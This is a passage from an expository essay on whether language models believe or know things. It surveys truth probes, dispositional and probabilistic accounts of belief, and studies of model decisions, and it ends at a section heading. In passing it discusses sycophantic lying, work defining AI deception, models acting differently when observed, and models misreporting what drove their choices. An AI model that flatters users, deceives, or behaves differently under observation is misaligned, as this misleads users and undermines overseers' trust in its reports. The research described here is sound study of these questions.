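For the weights to carry information, the system must include runs in which the world was different, people wrote different texts, and training produced different weights. The agent then knows p if p is true in every run that leads to exactly these weights. However, no one can say which runs to include, and some would surely contain the same training texts but different facts, because texts can be wrong. The definition also ascribes far too much knowledge about the texts themselves. Even a small change to the training data usually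 changes some weights slightly, so the exact weights may determine whether a particular sentence was in the data, even though the model could not tell us.

Treating the weights as a belief base is difficult for a different reason. Lorini's definition requires a set of formulas and a way to tell whether a formula belongs to it, but the weights are a long list of numbers. We could count a sentence as a member if the model affirms it when asked, but the answer may depend on the wording of the question and on the sampling. *Epi-Logic* avoids this problem because it applies only to agents whose assumptions designers have written down. To find a belief base inside the network, researchers would need a test that determines from the network's internal activity whether the model treats a given proposition as true.

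## Belief as an internal representation of truth

Since a language model's weights contain no list of beliefs, researchers have looked for its beliefs in the network's activity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this is the best place to look, because a model's behaviour is weak evidence of what it believes, while researchers can inspect its internals. If we offer a person either a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, their choice shows which they think is more likely. A language model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about it. However, researchers can read every number the network computes, change any of them, and rerun the same input from the same starting state, which psychologists cannot do with a brain.

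Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a degree of confidence, and helps determine what the model outputs. They do not hold that belief always requires such a mechanism. Decision theorists, for example, derive a person's beliefs from preferences alone. Their definition suits the evidence available for language models. If no model had such a representation, they think describing models as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

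### How a probe works

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token in a sentence and revises them layer by layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers usually use the activations at or near the end of the sentence, which can reflect all or nearly all of it.

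A probe is a separate and much smaller model that receives these activations but not the sentence itself. To train one, researchers run many sentences labelled "true" or "false" through the language model, record the activations at one layer, and adjust the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels. The language model itself does not change. The researchers then test the probe on new sentences. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, uses this formula:

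probe output = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations minus their average over the training sentences, and w is a list of weights of the same length. To compute w · h, we multiply the matching entries and add the results. Suppose h had only two entries and training produced w = (2, −1). If "Paris is in France" gives h = (1.5, 0.4), then w · h = 2.6 and the output is 0.93. If "Paris is in Japan" gives h = (−1.0, 0.2), then w · h = −2.2 and the output is 0.10. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the output is higher for sentences whose activations lie further along it. Researchers call it a truth direction if it separates true sentences from false ones.

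Training will usually find some direction that fits the labels. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether such a direction represents belief. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and something other than belief could meet any one of them alone.

| Criterion | Requirement | What else could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | A representation of "true and widely believed" |
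| Coherence | The readings obey the laws of logic or probability, apply to combinations of sentences, and do not change when a sentence is reworded | A representation of whether a sentence contains "not", if we check only pairs of opposites |
| Uniformity | The same probe works across subjects | A representation of whether a sentence sounds like a textbook |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output | A representation that makes the answer "yes" more likely, whatever the question |

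### Accuracy and the negation test

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs would help explain why language models succeed at so many tasks. They choose accuracy over reasonableness because truth is much easier to check, although requiring only reasonable beliefs might seem fairer. A developer who controlled all of a model's training text could fill it with well-supported falsehoods, which the model could then reasonably believe. They do not require accuracy on every subject, just as someone interpreting an unknown language would start with sentences about whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later.

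In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, with good results. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for the language model LLaMA 30b, using sentences about animals, cities, companies and other topics. They trained each probe on all topics but one, then tested it on the omitted topic. When that topic was scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time.

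Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored only about 18%, so the negation did affect the readings, but not in the right way. They next trained new probes on all the original topics, including the affirmative versions of the test sentences, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. These probes still scored only 53% to 60% on the negated facts. They had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but not in slightly different ones.

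More recent work suggests that this failure depends partly on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one.

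In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds. The early layers seem to represent a mixture of truth and grammatical form, which later layers separate. This cannot fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. The newer model, the simpler probes and the more regular sentences may also have helped.

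Adding negated sentences to the training data is easy, but other properties that correlate with truth are harder to rule out. Researchers can only train and test on sentences they can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". Nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score as well as one that detected truth. It could score better if some labels are wrong. One sentence in Azaria and Mitchell's data states that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not unambiguously true.

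Researchers can rule out that an internal representation tracks what is widely believed, rather than what is true, by including popular misconceptions labeled false. To rule out that it tracks what scientists accept, they would need sentences on which scientists are wrong, and they could hardly label those. The difference between truth and these substitutes matters most for the questions where we most want to know what a model believes, such as whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment.

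### Coherence

Researchers do not need labels to test for coherence. We do not know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but an agent's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to train probes without any labels, a method they called contrast-consistent search. Each training example is a pair consisting of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If p(x) is the probe's output for x, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

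(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)})²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues often reached more than 80% accuracy on several models.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple facts and their negations. The probes met both conditions but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The minimum is 50%, because the method does not determine which end of the scale means "true". The last-layer probe had learned to detect the word "not". Its output averaged 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each kind were true. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the same adjustment did not work here.

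A better adjustment might remove this particular failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann also show that coherence cannot single out truth. Let W be "x is widely believed". For any probability function Pr,

Pr(x and W) + Pr(not-x or not-W) = 1,

because the second statement is the negation of the first. A probe for "true and widely believed" can therefore satisfy the laws of probability just as well as a probe for truth. Checking more complicated combinations of sentences would exclude some substitutes, but many would remain.

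### Uniformity

If one probe worked for every subject, we could use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Poulis and colleagues found clear limits to how well probes generalize in small models. Their probes for simple facts also worked for pairs of facts joined by "and", but not for statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained directly on lists of five reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also transferred poorly to sums with two, and even worse to sums with three.

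The direction also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence, training produced a direction almost perpendicular to the original one for simple facts.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied larger models, chiefly Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and reached a more favourable conclusion. A probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. They also warn that the ordinary angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether probes transfer, because activations hardly vary along most of the thousands of dimensions. A measure that gives these dimensions little weight predicted transfer almost perfectly. The right angles that Poulis and colleagues found may therefore overstate how much the directions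 differ, though their probes also discriminated less well at some layers when the prompt changed.

The probes of Ying and colleagues failed on what they call sycophantic lying. They asked a model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with the user's favoured answer and a biography of the user, such as "I have a PhD in Mathematics from Berkeley", and collected the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth barely distinguished these answers from unchanged ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a mathematician's opinion is evidence, so in some of these cases the model may have changed its belief instead of lying about it. If so, a truth probe should not mark the new answer as false.

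Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all their data, including the sycophantic answers, and it performed well on all of it. They conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of sentence may find a mixture of the two. Training on varied data is therefore a better way to look for a uniform representation than training on one kind of sentence and hoping the probe works on others.

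### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

To explain why a model must use a representation for it to count as a belief, Levinstein and Herrmann describe an uncle whose stock market forecasts are always wrong. A nephew who reverses them will forecast well. The nephew's forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's, but they do not represent what the uncle believes, because the uncle buys shares based on his own forecasts. A probe could likewise extract accurate information from activations that the model does not use as a guide to what is true. For the same reason, a probe's output of 0.9 need not be the model's credence. Training the probe adjusts only the probe, not the language model, to give accurate probabilities.

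Researchers test whether a model uses a representation of truth by changing its activations and observing the output. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, shifted the activations from the "true" side of a candidate direction to the "false" side, or the reverse, and measured the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". Systematic changes in the answers are evidence that the model uses the direction. A belief's expected effect in other tasks is harder to specify because it depends on the rest of the computation. For example, more accurate beliefs would help a model whether it was trying to inform or to deceive, but the outputs would be very different.

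A representation can also meet the uniformity criterion without meeting the use criterion. Ying and colleagues found that shifting activations along a specialised truth direction made Llama favour correct answers more strongly over incorrect ones, while shifting them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction contains information about truth in every subject they tested, but the model may not use it to produce its answers. On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, a single representation must do well on all four criteria to count as a belief.

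Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against the four criteria. They used linear probes on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, and on the outputs of single attention heads, which copy information between tokens. In large models, the probes separated true from false statements well, and shifting activations along the probe directions reliably changed behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, in agreement with Ying and colleagues. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads.

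Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard theories, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by a few basic roles it plays. This conclusion is the best support so far for Herrmann and Levinstein's approach, but the moderate coherence is its weak point. A model whose readings change when we reword a sentence does not have one definite belief about what the sentence means.

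### The objection that interpretation must start from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that these methods are too fragile to show what a model believes, and that researchers should start from behaviour in many settings. They compare searching for beliefs in activations to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, an example from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone doing so would conclude that flight exists.

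Friedman and Duede's main worry is that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a proposition, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, an agent might be instructed to assume that the tests passed while it drafts a release plan. Its representation of "the tests passed" could affect every step of the plan and fit well with its other representations, even if the agent does not believe that they passed. According to Friedman and Duede, belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. They doubt that current probes can detect this difference. They also raise the possibility that a model's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones.

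They propose severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. As an example of useful behavioural work, they cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues that did not need a probe. Models gave their view on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and then chose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

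Friedman and Duede are right that probes are fragile, as the results on negation, counting and sycophancy show. But researchers can also read a probe in many contexts. They could give the agent four versions of the release task, with the test log either present or absent and a faulty release having either minor or serious consequences. The representation behaves like a belief if the probe's reading for "the tests passed" changes with the log but not with the consequences, and like an acceptance if the reading changes with the consequences.

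Behaviour alone is less informative here. An agent that refuses to release the software when the stakes are high may have stopped treating the tests as passed, or it may have the same credence as before but require more certainty before it acts. Behavioural tests also do not rule out that a model represents only what is widely believed, rather than what is true, since it would act on that too. Friedman and Duede themselves mention that models may behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them.

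The two approaches are compatible, because the criterion of use already requires a behavioural test, and Friedman and Duede agree that the internals are worth studying. Their objection is convincing against a probe tested on one kind of sentence in one kind of prompt, but it does not show that behaviour can replace probes.

### From represented belief to knowledge

A model can represent a false sentence as true, so even a representation that meets all four criteria corresponds to the operator B, not K. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) turns each of five philosophical definitions of knowledge into a condition that a language model could meet. It counts a model as believing p if the model has high confidence in p compared with the alternatives.

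| Definition | A model knows p if and only if |
|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, the model believes p and everything that follows from p, and it believes nothing that implies ¬p |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and we can at least partly interpret its justification for p |
| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Virtue-based | p is true, the model believes p, and only truthfulness motivates what causes the belief |
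| Predictive | The conditions for true belief probably hold for p and for those consequences of p that are relevant |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers about platypuses illustrate how the definitions of knowledge differ. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so on the true-belief definition the model does not know that they are. On the justified definition it does know this, because it gave a correct explanation when asked to reason step by step. It also knows this on the predictive definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right in most cases.

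The definition seems too strict about true belief. Many people who know about platypuses would say that mammals do not lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally do not. The definition also requires logical omniscience for knowledge, so taken literally it implies that neither people nor models know anything. Researchers can test only a sample of a belief's consequences, and the predictive definition formally adopts this practice.

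Treating knowledge as basic does not help much either. If a model's knowledge bank contains whatever the model outputs, then the model counts as knowing every falsehood it generates. The operator K is factive, meaning that only truths can be known, so this is not knowledge in K's sense. A separate store of knowledge inside the network would be more interesting, but Fierro and colleagues knew of no one who had found one, and they recommend the other definitions.

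They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. The virtue-based definition was the most popular among philosophers, favoured by 62% of them and 57% of computer scientists. Justified true belief was favoured by 47% of philosophers and 57% of computer scientists. Only 11% of philosophers and 34% of computer scientists said that the language models of 2024 had knowledge, while 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said that language models could have it in theory.

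The definitions also differ over beliefs that are true by luck. The test program that sometimes crashes and leaves yesterday's log in place might crash on a day when the tests pass. An agent that then reads PASS in the old log has a true belief and can give a sensible justification, so it knows that the tests passed on the justified definition, but not in an interpreted system. Linda Zagzebski, the philosopher whose work the virtue-based definition draws on, would also deny that it knows, because it is right by accident. But the condition Fierro and colleagues give does not exclude such accidents, since the agent may have read the log purely to find out the truth.

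To show that the agent knows the tests passed, we therefore need to find out where its representation came from, in addition to having the probe reading and the test results. Researchers can change PASS to FAIL in the agent's context and read the probe again. If the reading stays high, the representation does not depend on the log, and the agent may represent the tests as passed only because tests usually pass. If the reading falls, the representation depends on the log, and whether the agent knows that the tests passed depends on how reliably the test program writes its logs, which no probe of the network can measure.

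## Belief as readiness to act or bet

Dispositionalists hold that believing p consists in being disposed to act as if p were true. On this view, someone who watches an agent release new software may conclude that it believes the tests passed, without looking inside the network. A disposition is a fact about what something would do in certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an idle agent can believe that the tests passed if it would release the software when asked. In a well-known version from 1990, quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus held that x believes S if x, given its desires, needs and circumstances, is "disposed to act as if S" obtains.

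### A definition for AI agents

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and two colleagues gave a definition of this kind as part of a definition of deception by AI systems. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent believes φ if:

1. it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ was false.

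The definition is applied to games in which the designer specifies the chance events, what each agent can observe and do, and the payoffs, so we can work out what an agent would do if it observed something it did not.

In the main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It sees its own type and either defends or retreats. An opponent sees this choice, but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent does not attack. Separately, it gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In equilibrium the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, while retreating would provoke an attack and leave it with 1.

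Suppose the signaller is weak and defends. The opponent does not attack, which is also what it would do if it had seen that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. Both conditions for belief hold, so the opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The signaller has seen that it is weak, but it would defend whatever its type, so the second condition fails and the definition does not let us say that it believes it is weak. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) explains that an agent's behaviour does not identify its belief about φ if it would respond in the same way whether φ was true or false. Similarly, a software agent whose only job is to email the new version number to customers sends the same email whether the tests passed or failed. We could learn more about what it believes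 by also letting it decide whether to release the software. On Marcus's view, the agent may have had the belief about the tests all along, because the belief depends on what it would do in situations that have not arisen.

Starace and colleagues describe Ward's definition as replacing belief with acceptance. Under this definition, an agent counts as believing that the tests passed if it follows an instruction to assume so but would change its plan if it saw them fail. By design, the definition does not separate belief from acceptance, the distinction that Friedman and Duede wanted probes to detect.

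The definition gives a strange result for cautious agents. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by releasing working software and loses 99 by releasing faulty software. It therefore releases the software only if its credence that the tests passed is above 0.99. Its credence is 0.95, so it holds the software back. It would also hold the software back if it had seen the tests fail, and would release it if it had seen them pass. According to the definition, the agent believes that the tests failed, although it considers this only 5% likely.

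### Belief without a commitment to consciousness

We can avoid this result by looking at a broad pattern of dispositions instead of a single decision. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits. A person is an extravert if they are disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever brain processes produce those dispositions. His own account of belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding that one was wrong. This makes it hard to say whether AI systems have beliefs, since researchers will, he expects, disagree for a long time about whether such systems are conscious.

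Schwitzgebel therefore introduces a second concept, belief*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model believes* that P if:

- it consistently affirms P when someone asks about P directly;
- it often outputs P, or text that agrees with P, when P is relevant to another question;
- it rarely denies P or its obvious consequences, or professes ignorance about them;
- it commonly draws straightforward conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is writing;
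- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

The cautious agent does not believe* that the tests failed if it would answer "they probably passed" when asked.

The conditions are deliberately vague, and Schwitzgebel recommends ascribing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. For example, a nursing robot leaves pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. If the robot returns to the drawer, tells a colleague that the pills are there, and calls for help when it finds the drawer empty, it is useful to say it believed* they were there. Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon drop the asterisk when they speak.

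In March 2025 he judged that language models did not generally meet the conditions, although they did well on common knowledge such as the capital of France. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. More capable models are more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief predicted 16 kinds of answers and decisions well in the strongest models they tested, but much less well in weak ones.

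Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models have a folk psychology, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions. They think this requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act, and that the evidence for representations is strong. For example, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then use probes of its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

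The evidence about action is less clear. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a system that only produces text cannot act. They argue that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires. Coding agents divide a task into subgoals, write and debug code, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes things about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to follow its plan. But the user sets its goals, and it may start each session with no memory of the last. Its training, its instructions and the user's request may also give it competing tendencies instead of coherent desires.

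Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a prompt can change what a model does. One reply is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and does not always say what it believes. The first reply fits the earlier treatment of an agent's context as its local state. The second makes the theory hard to test, because a model that says whatever pleases the user could have almost any beliefs. They leave the question open and call for research on how stable models' strategies in games are when the prompt changes.

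### Belief as a probability above a threshold

The cautious agent's choice depends on both its credence and what it stands to lose. Van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, give a logic that starts from credences. A model in this logic is a finite Kripke model in which the accessibility relation is an equivalence relation and every world has a positive probability. As in the guard that Nasiri and colleagues propose, the agent's credence in φ is the probability of φ given everything it knows, and it knows φ exactly when this credence is 1. Belief requires only a credence above a fixed threshold c, which is at least 1/2 and less than 1. If P_w(φ) is the agent's credence in φ in world w, then:

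B φ is true in w if and only if P_w(φ) > c.

Suppose a ticket costs $9 and pays $10 if φ is true. The agent's expected profit is 10 × P_w(φ) − 9 dollars, which is positive exactly when P_w(φ) is above 0.9. With a belief threshold of 0.9, an agent that maximises its expected profit will buy the ticket if it believes φ. In the first section, after seeing a green badge, agent B had a credence of about 0.95 that the tests had passed. It would buy a ticket on this, so it believes that they passed, although it does not know it.

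| Principle | Formula | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent believes whatever it knows | K φ → B φ | Yes |
| It does not believe a contradiction | ¬B(φ ∧ ¬φ) | Yes |
| It does not believe both a statement and its negation | B φ → ¬B ¬φ | Yes |
| It knows what it believes | B φ → K B φ | Yes |
| It knows what it does not believe | ¬B φ → K ¬B φ | Yes |
| It believes whatever it knows to follow from one of its beliefs | K(φ → ψ) → (B φ → B ψ) | Yes |
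| Whatever it believes is true | B φ → φ | No |
| Distribution | B(φ → ψ) → (B φ → B ψ) | No |
| It believes the conjunction of any two of its beliefs | (B φ ∧ B ψ) → B(φ ∧ ψ) | No |

The agent knows what it believes because its credences are the same in every world it cannot rule out. This is an idealisation, and the logic does not imply that a language model can report its own credences. The agent is also still partly logically omniscient, since it believes every logical consequence of each individual belief.

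The distribution axiom is true in every Kripke model, so no accessibility relation can represent this kind of belief in general. Van Eijck and Renne instead attach to each world a list of sets of worlds. The agent believes φ if the list includes the set of all worlds where φ is true that the agent cannot rule out. For a threshold of 1/2, they give a complete set of axioms, from which every valid formula follows, and credit Wolfgang Lenzen with the first such result. They leave the problem open for higher thresholds.

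### The lottery paradox

Suppose an agent believes a statement when its credence in it is above 1/2. Its beliefs are then not closed under conjunction, as a race between three horses that are equally likely to win shows. The agent's credence that horse 1 will lose is 2/3, so it believes this, and it believes the same of horse 2. But its credence that both will lose is only 1/3, because that happens only if horse 3 wins, so it does not believe the conjunction.

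The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox applies the same reasoning to very high probabilities. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, the agent believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. If it also believed the conjunction of these beliefs, it would believe that every ticket will lose, although it knows that one will win.

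Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. For any threshold c below 1, a lottery with more than 1/(1 − c) tickets produces the same result, so a threshold of 0.999 fails for a lottery of 1,001 tickets. We must give up the threshold, closure under conjunction, or the requirement that beliefs be consistent. Van Eijck and Renne give up closure. They see nothing paradoxical in general about a conjunction being less probable than its parts.

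Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) keep closure by measuring the strength of a belief differently. Each formula in their agent's belief base has a weight, and the agent believes φ with strength k if it could still deduce φ after losing any stored information with a total weight of at most k. A conjunction is then as strong as its weakest part. But suppose the agent stores "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on for every ticket, along with "one ticket will win", each with a weight of 5. The base is inconsistent, and losing information with a total weight of at most 4 would remove none of these formulas, so the agent implicitly believes everything, including contradictions, with strength 4. For uncertain claims like those about the tickets, giving up closure seems better.

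### Reading a long report

Suppose an agent writes a report containing twenty independent claims, and its credence in each is 0.95. Its credence that all twenty are true should be 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If the threshold for belief is 0.9, the agent believes every claim but does not believe that the whole report is correct. In symbols, B φ₁ ∧ … ∧ B φ₂₀ is true, while B(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₂₀) is false.

Even if the agent is perfectly calibrated, so that 95% of such claims are true, a report of twenty contains one false claim on average. If the claims are independent, fourteen are enough to make an error more likely than not. With fifty, the probability of an error is about 0.92, so the agent believes every claim and also believes that the report contains an error. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, because authors often stand by everything in a book while admitting in the preface that it must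 contain mistakes. For a report of twenty claims to have a 95% chance of being entirely correct, the agent would need a credence of about 0.997 in each.

A reader of a long report should therefore ask which claims a conclusion depends on. If the agent's recommendation to release depends on only three of the claims, the probability that all three are true is about 0.86. If it depends on all twenty, confidence in each individual claim gives the recommendation little support.

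These figures assume that the claims are independent. If all twenty come from one log, and the log is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the probability that the whole report is correct is 0.95. If exactly one claim must be false, as in a lottery with twenty tickets, the probability is 0. The agent would be right to write "95% sure" beside every sentence in all these cases, so the reader also needs either to know which claims share a source or to ask for the agent's credence in the conclusion.

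### The lookup table

Some critics object that dispositions are not enough for belief. In a kind of example that the philosopher Ned Block made famous in 1981, a machine has a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and it answers by looking up the current conversation. It would have the same dispositions to speak as an intelligent person but would seem to believe nothing. Nobody could build such a table for a modern language model, but the objection is about what belief is, so it does not depend on whether the machine could exist.

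Schwitzgebel discusses a similar case, an entity made of solid balsa wood that always behaves like someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. He points out that theories defining belief by outward behaviour alone imply that the balsa wood has this belief. His own theory also requires conscious experience, so an entity with no experiences would be a borderline believer at most. Belief* has no such requirement, and a large enough lookup table could satisfy all five of its conditions.

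The objection is strong against the claim that belief is nothing more than dispositions to behave. It matters less if we ascribe beliefs to predict what an agent will do, because the table and the person would behave identically. However, we can observe only a sample of any system's behaviour, and knowing how the system works helps us judge whether the pattern will continue. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained to play Othello, a game that can begin with any of four moves. Researchers left out of its training all games that began with one particular move, but the model played those games just as well as the others. A table copied from its training games would have had no entries for them.

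### Reading beliefs from choices without knowing the goals

Another objection is that we cannot infer an agent's beliefs from its choices unless we already know what it wants. A bet reveals a credence only if the agent wants the money and values each additional dollar equally. Agents with different credences can also make the same choice. Suppose two agents refuse to release some software. One has a credence of 0.85 that the tests passed and considers a faulty release nine times as bad as a working one is good, so it requires a credence above 0.9. The other has a credence of 0.4 and considers a faulty release only as bad as a working one is good, so it requires a credence above 0.5.

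Many dispositionalists accept that belief and desire must be defined together. According to *AI Wellbeing*, they must check whether all of an agent's dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. The agent's further choices can then help separate belief from desire. If an agent first refuses to release the software, then releases it as soon as it learns that users can easily return to the old version, it probably refused more because of the harm a fault could do than because it doubted the tests.

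*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) presents a computational model that makes inferences of this kind. The model represents how an agent's beliefs and goals lead to plans and actions, and works backwards from the agent's actions to its likely goals and beliefs. It then calculates the probability of a statement about those beliefs, expressed as a formula of epistemic logic.

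Different combinations of belief and desire may still fit the same choices. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when a decision was presented as a bet than when it was described in other terms with the same payoffs. The models might have had inconsistent beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could also explain the difference.

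Agents' beliefs are easier to infer because their goals come from users, although Goldstein and Levinstein count this source of goals against agents. For example, a user might tell an agent to treat a faulty release as nine times as bad as a working one is good. If the agent follows this instruction, a decision to release shows that its credence that the release works is above 0.9.

### A study of "superficial belief"

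In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (June 2026), Freedman and Toni tested whether models' choices follow a stable pattern and whether the models can say what drives those choices. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on each of four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the stated aim was the best five-year outcome for patients. Each option beat its rival on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. They also asked the model to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

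The researchers tested four small models or model families, each with and without extended reasoning. For every combination of model, setting and topic, they used 4,800 responses to 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. They then predicted its choices on 100 new problems, using the formula

probability of choosing A = σ(β₀ + Σ β_f d_f)

Here σ is the function used earlier for linear probes, β₀ is a constant, β_f is the weight of attribute f, and d_f is the number of levels by which A is better than B on that attribute. Suppose β₀ is 0, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety has a weight of 1.0. Drug A is one level better than B on efficacy, two levels worse on safety, and equal on everything else. The sum is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so the probability of choosing A is about 0.38. The formula predicts that the model will probably choose B, because A's disadvantage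 on safety outweighs its advantage on efficacy.

The formula correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on the new problems, but models named the attribute it identified as most important in only 61.0% of cases. Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes contributed about equally (42%) than when one clearly dominated (11%). Still, models did not name attributes arbitrarily. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

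Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the formula's attribute. Removing the formula's attribute from the prompt changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. So the pattern in a model's past choices was a better guide to what influenced its choice than the reason it gave.

The study concludes that the models have "superficial belief" only in a weak sense. The models behave as if they have local priorities, but their answers vary somewhat with repeated sampling and with the order of the attributes and the two options in the prompt. The study covers only artificial choices between pairs of options, and does not show that the priorities connect to a model's wider view of the world.

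The weights may also reflect preferences rather than beliefs. A model that gives safety a high weight may believe that safety contributes a lot to patients' five-year outcomes, or it may care about safety for its own sake. The prompt names an aim, but the model may also pursue others. Researchers could test this by telling the model how much each attribute contributes to the outcome and then re-estimating the weights. If the weights changed to match the information, they would reflect beliefs about what helps patients. If they stayed the same, they would look more like fixed preferences.

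## Doubts that language models literally believe anything

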